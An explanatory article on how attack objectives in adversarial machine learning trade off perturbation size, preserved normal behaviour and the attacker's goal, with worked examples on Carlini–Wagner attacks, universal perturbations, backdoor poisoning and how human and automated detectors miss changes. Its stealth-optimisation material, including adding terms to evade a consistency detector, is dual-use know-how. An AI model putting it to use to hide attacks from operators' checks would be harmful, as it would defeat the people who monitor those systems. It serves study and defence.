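# Attack objectives that balance perturbation size, normal behaviour and the attacker's goal

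## What an attack objective is and whom the attacker is hiding from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. An attacker may add faint noise to a photograph so that an image classifier names the wrong object, slip altered examples into a training set, or overwrite some of the numbers in a trained model. Researchers usually find such attacks by optimisation: they define a quantity, called the attack objective, that is lower for better attacks, and use an algorithm to search for the change that minimises it. The objective has up to three parts: a goal term, which favours the outcome the attacker wants; a benign-behaviour term, which keeps the system's answers to ordinary inputs the same; and a size term, which keeps the change small.

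### From training a model to attacking it

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each weight increased, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

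Training adjusts a model's weights while holding the data fixed, and an attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the input while holding the weights fixed, as the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe. The gradient then gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The attacker can use it to raise the loss on the correct label until the model gives a different answer, or to lower the loss on a chosen wrong label, which steers the model towards that mistake. In the notes' example, noise too faint to see changes a classifier's answer for a picture of a pig to "airliner".

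A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, shows how faint noise can have a large effect. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the output rises most when every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε. The output then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 1. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the output by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. Deep networks are at best roughly linear around a given input, but Mądry and colleagues report that random noise seldom causes them to make mistakes while noise along the gradient causes many, which fits the arithmetic for the linear model.

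### The general form

Most attack objectives fit one pattern:

total loss = goal term + λ1 × benign-behaviour term + λ2 × size term

The trade-off weights λ1 and λ2 set how much a loss of normal behaviour or a larger change counts against progress on the goal. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) organise their survey of the field, *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, around this sum. They write it without weights and call its parts adversarial inconsistency, benign consistency and stealthiness. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) use a weighted version and call the same parts efficacy, specificity and fidelity.

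Researchers mostly measure a perturbation's size with a norm. Suppose an attacker changes four pixels by 3, 0, −4 and 0. The L0 norm counts the changed entries and equals 2. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, here 5, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. Mądry and colleagues mention other options, including small rotations and the distance between the activations that two images produce inside another network.

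An attacker can limit the size of a change, or its damage to normal behaviour, with a weighted penalty or with a hard limit, called a budget. Suppose that a change of size d leaves a goal loss of (10 − d)², and that the attacker adds a penalty of λ2 × d². The minimum is at d = 10/(1 + λ2), so a weight of 4 gives a change of size 2, as does a budget of 2. On a harder input, with a goal loss of (20 − d)², the same weight gives a change of size 4, while the budget still gives 2. A penalty therefore lets the change grow when the attack is harder, while a budget keeps the size fixed and leaves the attack further from its goal. Pang and colleagues move from budgets to penalties because, they argue, fixing a limit amounts to fixing a weight. This is true for one problem at a time, as in the example, but holds more loosely for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Many attacks combine the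 two. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, state the standard problem as finding the smallest change that succeeds within a budget the attacker has chosen. They also describe the Carlini–Wagner loss, a well-known penalty, which adds to the size of the change a constant c times the margin by which the correct label still leads. Here the weight is on the goal term, so a large c has the same effect as a small λ2, and attackers have to search for a suitable value.

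### Four things an attacker can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model, or the data that the finished model receives. To describe the objective, it helps to split the last group by whether the attacker designs a change for one input or for many. Every setting needs a term for the attacker's goal, but the terms for perturbation size and normal behaviour vary between settings.

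| Setting | What the attacker changes | Size term | Benign-behaviour term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at test time | A single image, text or recording | Distance from the original input | None |
| One perturbation for many inputs | A pattern that the attacker adds to every input | Norm of the pattern | Only if some of those inputs are not targets |
| Training data or updates | Training examples, or one participant's contribution to a shared model | Distance from honest examples or updates | Yes |
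| Stored weights | The parameters of a finished model | Number or size of the altered weights | Yes |

An attack on a single input needs no benign-behaviour term because it changes neither the model nor any other input. Wu and colleagues list a benign-consistency entry for this case, but it contains only the original model and the original input. The attacker alters neither during the search, so the entry is a constant. It expresses the precondition that the model labelled the clean input correctly.

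A universal perturbation is one pattern that changes the model's answer on most inputs. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, gives two conditions for such a pattern: its norm stays under a limit, and it changes the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, the pattern has to work on at least four images in five. Since every image is a target, the attacker has no normal behaviour to preserve unless the attack is meant to affect only some classes. For example, a pattern on a camera lens may be meant to make the model misread one kind of object, but it also falls on everything else in view, and a system that suddenly misreads everything will draw attention. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) adds a constraint that limits the "leakage" of the effect to classes outside the chosen one. This constraint is a benign-behaviour term, even though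 the attacker leaves the model itself unchanged.

Attacks on training go by the name of poisoning. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. In model poisoning the attacker controls parameters directly, for instance in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server that combines them. A common aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. For a backdoor, Wu and colleagues fill in all three terms:

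- the poisoned example should resemble the clean one;
- the resulting model should label clean inputs correctly;
- the resulting model should give the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger.

An attacker who can only poison data does not run the training, and so cannot minimise the loss over the weights directly. But most of the training set is still clean, and the victim's own training lowers the benign-behaviour term by fitting the clean data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, since someone must later present the trigger.

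An attacker who targets stored weights edits a finished model. Every input passes through the same weights, so an edit that produces the desired mistake on one input may disturb thousands of others. The benign-behaviour term therefore matters most here. The size term measures the distance between the old and new weights. If the attack also relies on a trigger, Wu and colleagues add a second size term for the change to the input. An attacker who holds the model file may be able to set the weights to any numerical value, while one who targets a model already in a device's memory may only be able to flip individual bits.

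Pang and colleagues treat these cases as special cases of a single problem. If the attacker cannot change the model and has one target, the problem becomes the single-input attack. If the attacker cannot change the input, it becomes poisoning, and if the attack must use one shared perturbation and one target label, it becomes the backdoor. They conclude that an attacker cannot achieve all three aims at once, because success requires either a visible change to the input or side effects on other inputs. This is strictly true only if the attacker will accept neither. An attacker who tolerates a little of both can often do well, and Pang and colleagues find that small changes to the input and model reinforce each other when the attacker optimises them together.

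### Who is looking

The terms correspond to different observers. The size term helps hide the attack from inspection of the change, whether by a person looking at an image, a curator browsing a dataset, or a filter that measures the length of an update. The benign-behaviour term helps hide it from an operator who watches accuracy on ordinary inputs, or from users who would complain if the system got worse. The goal term is only for the attacker, who checks whether the attack works. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot run that check.

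Whether an attack is stealthy therefore depends on both the attack and how the data are inspected. Wu and colleagues give the example of a visible trigger, such as a yellow square on a photograph. A person can still name the object in the photograph, so someone who checks labels one image at a time may accept it. But someone who looks through the whole class may well become suspicious on finding the same square on many images.

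*Hide and Seek* (2022) points out that attack papers seldom measure the stealth they claim, and that very few have used human evaluators or numerical measures of similarity. It applies 24 numerical metrics to attack images and adds a user study. One of its questions is whether people can pick out a malicious image without seeing the clean original. Metrics that compare an attack image with its original assume an inspector who has both, but a moderator or customer usually has only the attack image. A limit on the perturbation's norm can therefore be stricter than the attacker needs, and an image within that limit can still have an oddity that people notice at once.

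Each inspection covers a different part of the objective, so a defence at one point leaves the others open. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their survey, conclude that isolated defences are insufficient against attacks that coordinate several stages of a model's life. An attack that passes one check can still leave a measurable difference somewhere else.

### Counting successes and alarms

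A detector is any check that assigns a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Studies also report quantities such as clean accuracy and attack success rate. In an invented example, a tester has 10,000 ordinary images and 100 images with a trigger. The original model labels 9,400 of the ordinary images correctly and the backdoored model labels 9,350 correctly, so clean accuracy falls from 94% to 93.5%. The backdoored model gives the attacker's label to 90 of the 100 triggered images, so the attack success rate is 90%.

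The tester then runs a detector on all the images:

| Threshold | Ordinary images flagged | False positive rate | Triggered images flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 25 of 100 | 25% |

The attack and the detector are the same in both rows. A detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. The success rate also needs to be corrected for successful attacks that are detected. If 54 of the 60 images that the detector flags at the lower threshold are among the attacker's 90 successes, only 36 of the 100 attempts both succeed and go undetected.

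The accuracy check also has a threshold, even if nobody has written it down. On a test set of 1,000 images, chance alone shifts a measured accuracy of 94% by about 0.75 percentage points either way, so an operator using a set that small could easily miss the half-point drop. How far the attacker must lower the benign-behaviour term depends on how closely the operator checks accuracy.

False alarms also help the attacker. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger in live use, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for every triggered image that arrives, and at a 60% detection rate it still misses two in five triggered images. Few operators can investigate so many false alarms for each real attack, so they raise the threshold, and the attacker can then make a larger change without being detected.

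## The term that keeps the change small

A size term needs a measure of how large a change is. Most attacks on images use the L0, L2 or L∞ norm, and these can rank the same changes differently. Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and brighten it in three ways:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
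| Four pixels brighter by 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All 16 pixels brighter by 0.1 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The three changes are equal in the L2 norm. The single bright dot is the smallest in L0, and the overall brightening is the smallest in L∞. An attacker who penalises L0 therefore ends up with a few strong spots, and one who penalises L∞ ends up with faint noise over the whole picture. None of the norms depends on where the changed pixels are or whether they get lighter or darker. A checkerboard that alternately lightens and darkens the 16 pixels by 0.1 would have the same three norms as the overall brightening, but a viewer would see a texture instead of a slightly lighter grey.

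Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write L∞ limits in those steps. A limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The L2 norm grows with image size. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7 on a 32 × 32 colour image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour image, so L2 figures are hard to compare between datasets with different image sizes.

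### From a constraint to a penalty

The most direct way to state the attacker's problem is as a constraint: find the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen label, while every pixel stays within its valid range. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples, started from this version and found it too hard to solve. A label changes abruptly, and a small step usually leaves it as it was, so the label itself gives gradient descent no direction. They minimised a weighted sum instead:

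c × (L2 distance)² + loss on the chosen label

They then repeated the search with different values of c to find the smallest change that still fooled the model.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved the constant to the other term:

size of the change + c × f(changed image)

Here the goal term f is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the chosen label. They compared seven candidates for f and got the best results with one that measures how far the chosen label's score falls below the highest score among the other labels. Because c multiplies f, a large c lets the change grow instead of keeping it small.

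An L2 penalty suits gradient descent because it varies smoothly. The L0 norm jumps from one whole number to the next, so Carlini and Wagner built their L0 attack from their L2 attack. They ran the L2 attack, froze the pixels that contributed little, and repeated this with the remaining pixels until the attack no longer worked.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

A linear classifier shows what c does. Suppose that the correct label leads by a margin of 2 and that the weights have an L2 norm of 4. The fastest way to reduce the lead is to move the image directly against the weights, and each unit of distance then takes 4 off the lead. After a distance t the lead is 2 − 4t. The smallest successful change is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, if a tie counts as a success. The attacker minimises

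t² + c × max(0, 2 − 4t)

While t is below 0.5, the slope of this sum is 2t − 4c, which is zero at t = 2c. The best t therefore grows with c until it reaches 0.5 at c = 0.25. For larger c, the best t stays at 0.5, because once t passes 0.5 the goal term is zero and a longer step only adds to t².

| c | Best t | Lead that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Fails |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Succeeds |
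| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Succeeds |

At c = 0.1, the attacker finds the true minimum of the sum, 0.16 at t = 0.2, but the attack fails there. It succeeds at t = 0.5, where the sum is higher, at 0.25, because the extra distance adds more to the sum than success removes.

On a linear model, every c of 0.25 or more has the same ideal solution, but gradient descent can still overshoot it. With a step size of 0.1 and c = 1, t goes from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.72, well past the boundary. With c = 0.3, t takes nine steps to cross the boundary but lands closer to it, at 0.52.

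A second difficulty is that, in a real network, the direction that lowers the lead fastest may not be the shortest way across the boundary. The two are the same in a linear model, but a network's gradient changes direction as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the first steps greedy, so they follow whatever direction lowers f most easily, almost regardless of distance, and the search then settles on a needlessly large change. DeepFool, another well-known attack, does not use c. It treats the boundary as flat, takes the step that the linear formula gives, and repeats this from the new position until the label changes.

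To see how much the constant c matters, Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the changes were larger than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best found for any c, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest successful c, with 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps for each image.

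The search finds very small changes. In an extreme example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Carlini and Wagner fooled a network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Rounding can undo changes this small, because the optimiser works with fractions and a real image stores only whole-number pixel values. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as a success only if it still fools the network after rounding.

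### Fixed budgets

Most robustness tests now fix a budget ε for the size of the change instead of searching for the smallest one. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that helps the attacker. Later versions take several smaller steps and clip the result back into the budget after each one. The best known, projected gradient descent (PGD), also starts from a random point inside the budget.

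Speed is one reason for the shift. Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a model on new attacks generated at every training step, which would be impossible if each image took 200,000 gradient steps. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) uses ten steps per image on its two datasets of 32 × 32 photographs. A shared budget also makes defences easy to compare, because each model gets a single score, its accuracy under attack at that ε, which is usually 8/255. Testers often obtain this score with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

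Under a budget, however, the attack no longer minimises size. In the linear example, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 who keeps lowering the lead ends at t = 1. The wrong label then leads by 2, and the change is twice as large as it had to be. A score at one budget also conceals how much of the budget the attacker needed. Redgrave and Czajka tested at four budgets, and their accuracies for one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, show the difference:

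| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |

Testing the ordinary model only at 8/255 would give 0% accuracy and would not show that an attack with a quarter of that perturbation budget is nearly as effective.

### What people notice

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online to find out at which perturbation budgets people notice the change. They showed each person ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and one at each of four budgets. Participants did poorly at the lowest budgets, but they spotted the change more than half the time from 4/255 up, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255, the standard setting. They knew what to look for and had seen examples, so an unprepared viewer would probably notice less.

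In the same study, an ordinary bird classifier's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at a budget of 1/255, so the attacker did not need changes anywhere near the visible range. With standard adversarial training, the same design was still 27.8% accurate at 1/255, and fell to 4.6% only at 8/255. The defence pushes an attacker who wants reliable success towards changes that people can see, but in this case it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs to 34.6%.

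Noise within the same budget can be much harder to see on other images. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to portraits so that an image generator cannot learn the face. Volunteers saw each portrait next to its altered copy and had to pick the copy. They did no better than chance (50%) at 4/255, and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

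Visibility also depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that interpret images and text, all at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Every image came from an attack and people had to choose half of them, so these figures rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates. A second test mixed clean images with images from one of the two least visible attacks. People identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

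Some attackers search for changes inside an image generator, hoping the result will look natural, but this helps only sometimes. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 57% of images from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, and only 19% from the paper's own generator-based attack. The figure for an ordinary pixel-level attack was also about 19%. With eight participants, the study is good evidence only for the large gap between the two generator-based attacks.

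A patch changes a small region strongly, so its placement affects how visible it is. *IAP* (2025) chooses both the position and the contents of a patch to make it hard to see. In a test, 28 people who worked with machine learning compared pairs of clean and attacked images. They picked out 4.2% of these patches, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch.

### With and without the original

*Hide and Seek* covers far more attacks than these studies. *Hide and Seek* collected 1,526 responses from computer science students on 20 attacks, and varied what the viewer could compare an image with:

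| What the viewer had | Attack images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Other clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Viewers without a reference were more suspicious of all images and slightly worse at telling attacks from clean ones. False alarms nearly doubled, and the gap between the two columns shrank from about 50 points to 44. The paper nevertheless takes the rise in the last row as evidence against the view that people who do not know a dataset are easier to fool.

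*Hide and Seek* also tested how well each norm predicts detection, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For L2 the correlation was 0.80 when viewers had the original image, 0.57 when they had other clean images and 0.45 when they had no images to compare against. For L0 it was slightly negative, because the patches that altered the fewest pixels were the easiest to spot.

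Within the family of attacks that spread noise over the whole image, however, the correlation for L2 was 0.70 even when viewers had nothing to compare with. For L∞ it was close to zero, probably because most of these attacks used the full budget of 8/255, so their L∞ sizes varied too little to explain why viewers noticed some attacks more than others.

An attack that uses an Instagram-style photo filter as a backdoor trigger showed the widest gap between size and visibility. Its changes had the largest L2 norm, about 30 times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Viewers noticed 98.6% of the filtered images when shown the originals alongside them, but only 33% to 39% without the originals. Filtered photographs are common, so a viewer who sees only the result has little reason to suspect an attack. With Carlini and Wagner's smaller changes, viewers noticed only 23.3% of the images even next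 to the originals.

Noise also stood out on plain backgrounds and was harder to find in busy photographs, but a norm gives the same pixel change equal weight in blue sky and in foliage.

### Perceptual measures in place of norms

Researchers have tried to replace norms with measures closer to human vision. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and LPIPS uses a trained network to measure the distance between them. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47 as the budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255 and 32/255, while LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40. *RAID* does not call even the smallest of these changes imperceptible, because a good score on either measure does not show that people would miss the change.

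An attacker can also put such a measure into the objective. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, blend the outputs of ten existing attacks, and choose the blend by minimising

1.3 × (confidence in the correct label) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM)

This method returns to the weighted penalty because no operation can bring an image back to a chosen SSIM in the way that clipping each pixel after every step keeps it within an L∞ budget. Against one adversarially trained model, the method succeeded on 99.8% of images, with an SSIM of 0.94, while DiffAttack succeeded on 77.2%, with an SSIM of 0.91.

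Both scores are better, but the attack optimised SSIM and was then evaluated on it. It also improved on LPIPS, which it had not optimised, but Nafi and colleagues base their claim of invisibility on numerical measures. In *Hide and Seek*, the rank correlation between SSIM and human detection was between −0.5 and −0.6 when viewers did not have the original, so a high SSIM is at best moderate evidence that people won't notice the change.

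### Where size and detectability part ways

The norm is most useful as a guide when the inspector can compare an image with its original, or when attacks of one kind differ mainly in strength. Many detectors rely on other information. A bank checking a loan application, for example, has no earlier version of the record but knows what records usually look like.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Suppose a table holds age and years of work experience, both in standard deviations from the mean, with a correlation of 0.9. A change of (+2, +2) to an average record has an L2 norm of 2.8 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.2. A change of (+0.6, −0.6) has an L2 norm of 0.85 but a squared Mahalanobis distance of 7.2. A test with the usual 5% cut-off of 5.99 for the squared distance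 flags the small change and passes the large one, because people who are older than average seldom have less experience than average.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues applied such a test to five attacks on 11 datasets. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, nearly every record from the L∞ attacks was an outlier. Only 24% to 51% of the records from DeepFool, which minimises L2, were outliers, though it changed the outcome or left it wrong in more than 99% of cases. Part of this gap comes from the budget rather than the norm, because the L∞ attacks could move each feature by 30% of its range, while DeepFool stops soon after the label flips.

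The benchmark's success rates also count records that the model misclassified before the attack. On a dataset of software defects, Carlini and Wagner's attack on a linear model changed the records by zero on average but still had a success rate of 19.25%, the same as the model's error rate. The outlier test flagged 15.5% of these unchanged records, which is therefore its false positive rate.

A fairer comparison uses two attacks that both work. On a dataset about electricity prices, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack each succeeded more than 99% of the time against the same small neural network. DeepFool made smaller changes, with an average L2 norm of 0.049 against 0.073, but 25% of the records it produced were outliers, compared with 4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When He and colleagues measured the changes relative to the normal spread of each feature, DeepFool's were larger.

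Other detectors examine the model's outputs instead of measuring the input's distance from anything. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) runs two models on each driving scene, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. An object counts as consistent if both models find it in roughly the same place and give it the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each model's objects that match, and the detector flags a possible attack when the score is low. If the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

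The researchers report the detector's AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Against PGD at 16/255, the AUC exceeded 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models and reached 0.999 for the best pairs. The two models in each of these best pairs had similar designs. An attack on one also disrupted the other, but in a different way, so their outputs disagreed more.

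Size still affected detection indirectly. Detection improved as the budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255, because stronger attacks did more damage and so caused more disagreement. An attacker who shrinks the change to avoid this detector therefore gives up most of the attack's effect. One model's standard accuracy score fell only from 30.2 to 28.4 at 1/255, but to 0.18 at 16/255.

The alternative is to add a term for what the detector measures. Chen and colleagues added one that rewards agreement between the two models. For one pair, the consistency score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.34 under an attack that targeted both models without this term. Adding the term raised the score under attack to 0.52, and both models still failed almost completely. Even with nearly all the weight on agreement, the detector still had an AUC of 0.95. That is high, but an AUC doesn't give the false positive rate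 at a particular threshold. The detector processes 20 images a second, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual aim by changing an image so heavily that a person should no longer recognise it, while the model still gives its original, correct answer. Detectors that rely on the model's confidence, or on a related "energy" score from its outputs, caught none of these images because the model's confidence stayed as high as before. A detector that measured Mahalanobis distance among the model's internal features flagged all of the same images, with the same norms, although Borji found that an attacker can evade this detector too.

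## The term that keeps normal behaviour intact

A small change can do widespread damage if many inputs depend on what the attacker has changed, whether that is a universal perturbation, a training set or a set of weights. The benign-behaviour term measures this damage, which the size term does not include.

A model with two weights shows where the side effects come from. Its output is a weighted sum of two input values, and the attacker wants to raise that output by 1 on the input (3, 4). The smallest change to the weights that does this is (0.12, 0.16). It also raises the output by 0.96 on the input (4, 3), which points in nearly the same direction. If the attacker insists that the output on (4, 3) stay as it was, only one change is left, and it is more than three times as large:

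| Change to the weights | L2 norm | Effect on (3, 4), the target | Effect on (4, 3) | Effect on (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | +1 | +0.96 | 0 |
| (−0.43, 0.57) | 0.71 | +1 | 0 | −3.43 |

Protecting an input makes the change larger, and any input the attacker did not include remains unprotected. For example, the output on (4, −3), which the smaller change did not affect, now falls by 3.43. An attacker can protect only one input in a model with two weights, but hundreds of thousands in a linear model with a million weights. This helps to explain why attackers can alter large networks with few visible side effects.

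### Two ways to write the term

Attackers write the benign-behaviour term in two main ways. One is the ordinary training loss on correctly labelled samples:

average of loss(f′(x), y)

Here f′ is the attacked model and y is the correct label of the sample x. The other is the distance between the outputs of the attacked model and those of the original model, f:

average of ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖²

If the attacker changes the inputs but not the model, f(x + δ) replaces f′(x), where δ is the shared perturbation. Some attackers also match the activations inside the network.

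The loss on labelled samples falls when the attacked model answers correctly, whether or not the original model did. Suppose the original model gets 80 of 100 samples right, and the attacked model gets five of those wrong but corrects five old mistakes. Accuracy is still 80%, but ten answers have changed. The loss also falls when the model becomes more confident in a correct label. If that label's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the cross-entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.05, although comparing the two outputs would show a large shift.

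Output distance counts all of these changes and works on unlabelled data, but it does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. With two labels, a drop in the leading label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, even though it is much smaller than a drop from 0.99 to 0.60, which leaves the answer unchanged.

Both forms are averages, so damage to a small group can barely change them. If one class in a hundred fails completely, overall accuracy falls by at most about one percentage point. Neither form covers inputs that differ from everything in the attacker's sample, like (4, −3) in the example.

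### A pattern meant for a few classes

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, looked for a single perturbation that makes a classifier fail on chosen classes but leaves it accurate on the rest. The simplest approach, training the perturbation only on images from the chosen classes, also reduced accuracy on the others. When they tried it on five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 2.0% on those five and from 70.4% to 16.8% on the other 95. The objective did not count errors on those 95 classes, so nothing in the training limited them.

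Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the two groups separate losses:

α × L_t + β × L_nt

The goal term, L_t, is the margin by which the original label still leads on each targeted image, with a floor of zero. The benign-behaviour term, L_nt, is the cross-entropy between the model's output on an altered image from a non-targeted class and the label the model gave the clean image. The attack caps perturbation size at 10/255 in the L∞ norm instead of adding a size term. The model had classified every training image correctly, so its labels were also the true labels. L_nt is therefore both a loss on labelled samples and a rough comparison with the original model.

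With the two losses weighted equally, accuracy was 16.4% on the targeted classes and 53.1% on the others. The benign-behaviour term raised accuracy on the other classes by 36 points, but it also raised accuracy on the targeted classes by 14 points, which weakened the attack.

This result depended on the floor of zero in the goal term. Two alternatives without a floor kept optimising against images the model already misclassified, and the untouched classes lost 47 and 51 points instead of 17. The result also depended on filling each batch with equal numbers of images from the two groups. When Zhang and colleagues drew images at random instead, the untouched classes outnumbered the targeted ones by 19 to 1 and the attack barely worked, with losses of 8 points on the targeted classes and 1.8 on the others. Multiplying the weight of the goal term by 19 restored most of the effect. The number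 of benign samples in a batch therefore acts as an implicit trade-off weight.

The method's success varied widely with the classes and the network:

| Dataset and network | Targeted classes | Accuracy on targeted classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Seven of the ten | 90.8% → 9.5% | 93.6% → 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Natural outdoor scenes | 78.4% → 10.8% | 69.7% → 57.6% |
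| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Flowers | 75.4% → 44.6% | 69.9% → 45.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Aircraft | 86.0% → 7.3% | 78.3% → 62.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Space objects | 56.7% → 36.7% | 71.6% → 53.1% |

For flowers and space objects, the pattern harmed the other classes almost as much as its targets. Even in the better cases, the other classes usually lost 10 to 20 points of accuracy. The perturbation is more selective than one that attacks every class, but an operator who measured accuracy on 1,000 labelled images while it was in place would detect it.

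Attackers who flip bits in stored weights also need benign samples, and a modest number was enough in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues cut the training data to 100 images per class, less than a tenth of the full set, and attacked the aircraft classes on a ResNet-50. The targeted classes lost 52 points, compared with 65 using the full set, and the other classes lost 14.6 instead of 16.8.

In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also chose which wrong answer the model should give. In their example, the model reads a right-turn sign as a left-turn sign but still reads other signs correctly. The objective has the same two parts, but the goal term also raises the score of the chosen label. On ImageNet, the pattern moved about 73% of images from the targeted class to the chosen label, along with 14% to 17% of images from all the other classes.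 ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in a balanced test set each label should make up about 0.1% of the answers. An operator who only counted answers would see the chosen label more than 100 times too often. The 14% to 17% figure also understates the side effects, because it leaves out images from other classes that received a wrong label other than the chosen one.

Zhang and colleagues leave open why a pattern trained on a few classes works so well on the rest. Benz and colleagues point to earlier work in which the features of a universal perturbation dominated those of the image it was added to. If that is the reason, the network responds mainly to the pattern, whatever the image shows.

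### What an accuracy check can detect

Attacks on training data or weights can have much smaller side effects than these patterns, often smaller than an accuracy check can measure. Suppose that a model is right on 69.5% of 50,000 test images. The standard error, which is the typical error that comes from the choice of test images, is

√(0.695 × 0.305 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0021

or 0.21 percentage points. A drop of 0.1 points is a net loss of 50 correct answers and only half a standard error. An operator who compares the result with a figure from a different test set cannot tell such a drop from chance. For the drop to equal two standard errors, the operator would need about 850,000 labelled images.

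This argument holds only if the operator looks at nothing but the total. A defender with a trusted copy of the model can run both models on the same images and compare them answer by answer. If the attack breaks 300 correct answers and happens to fix 250 wrong ones, the net loss is still 50, but 550 answers have changed, whereas none would change in an untouched model. The comparison also measures the lost accuracy more precisely. The standard error of the difference is √550 / 50,000, or about 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.21, because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise.

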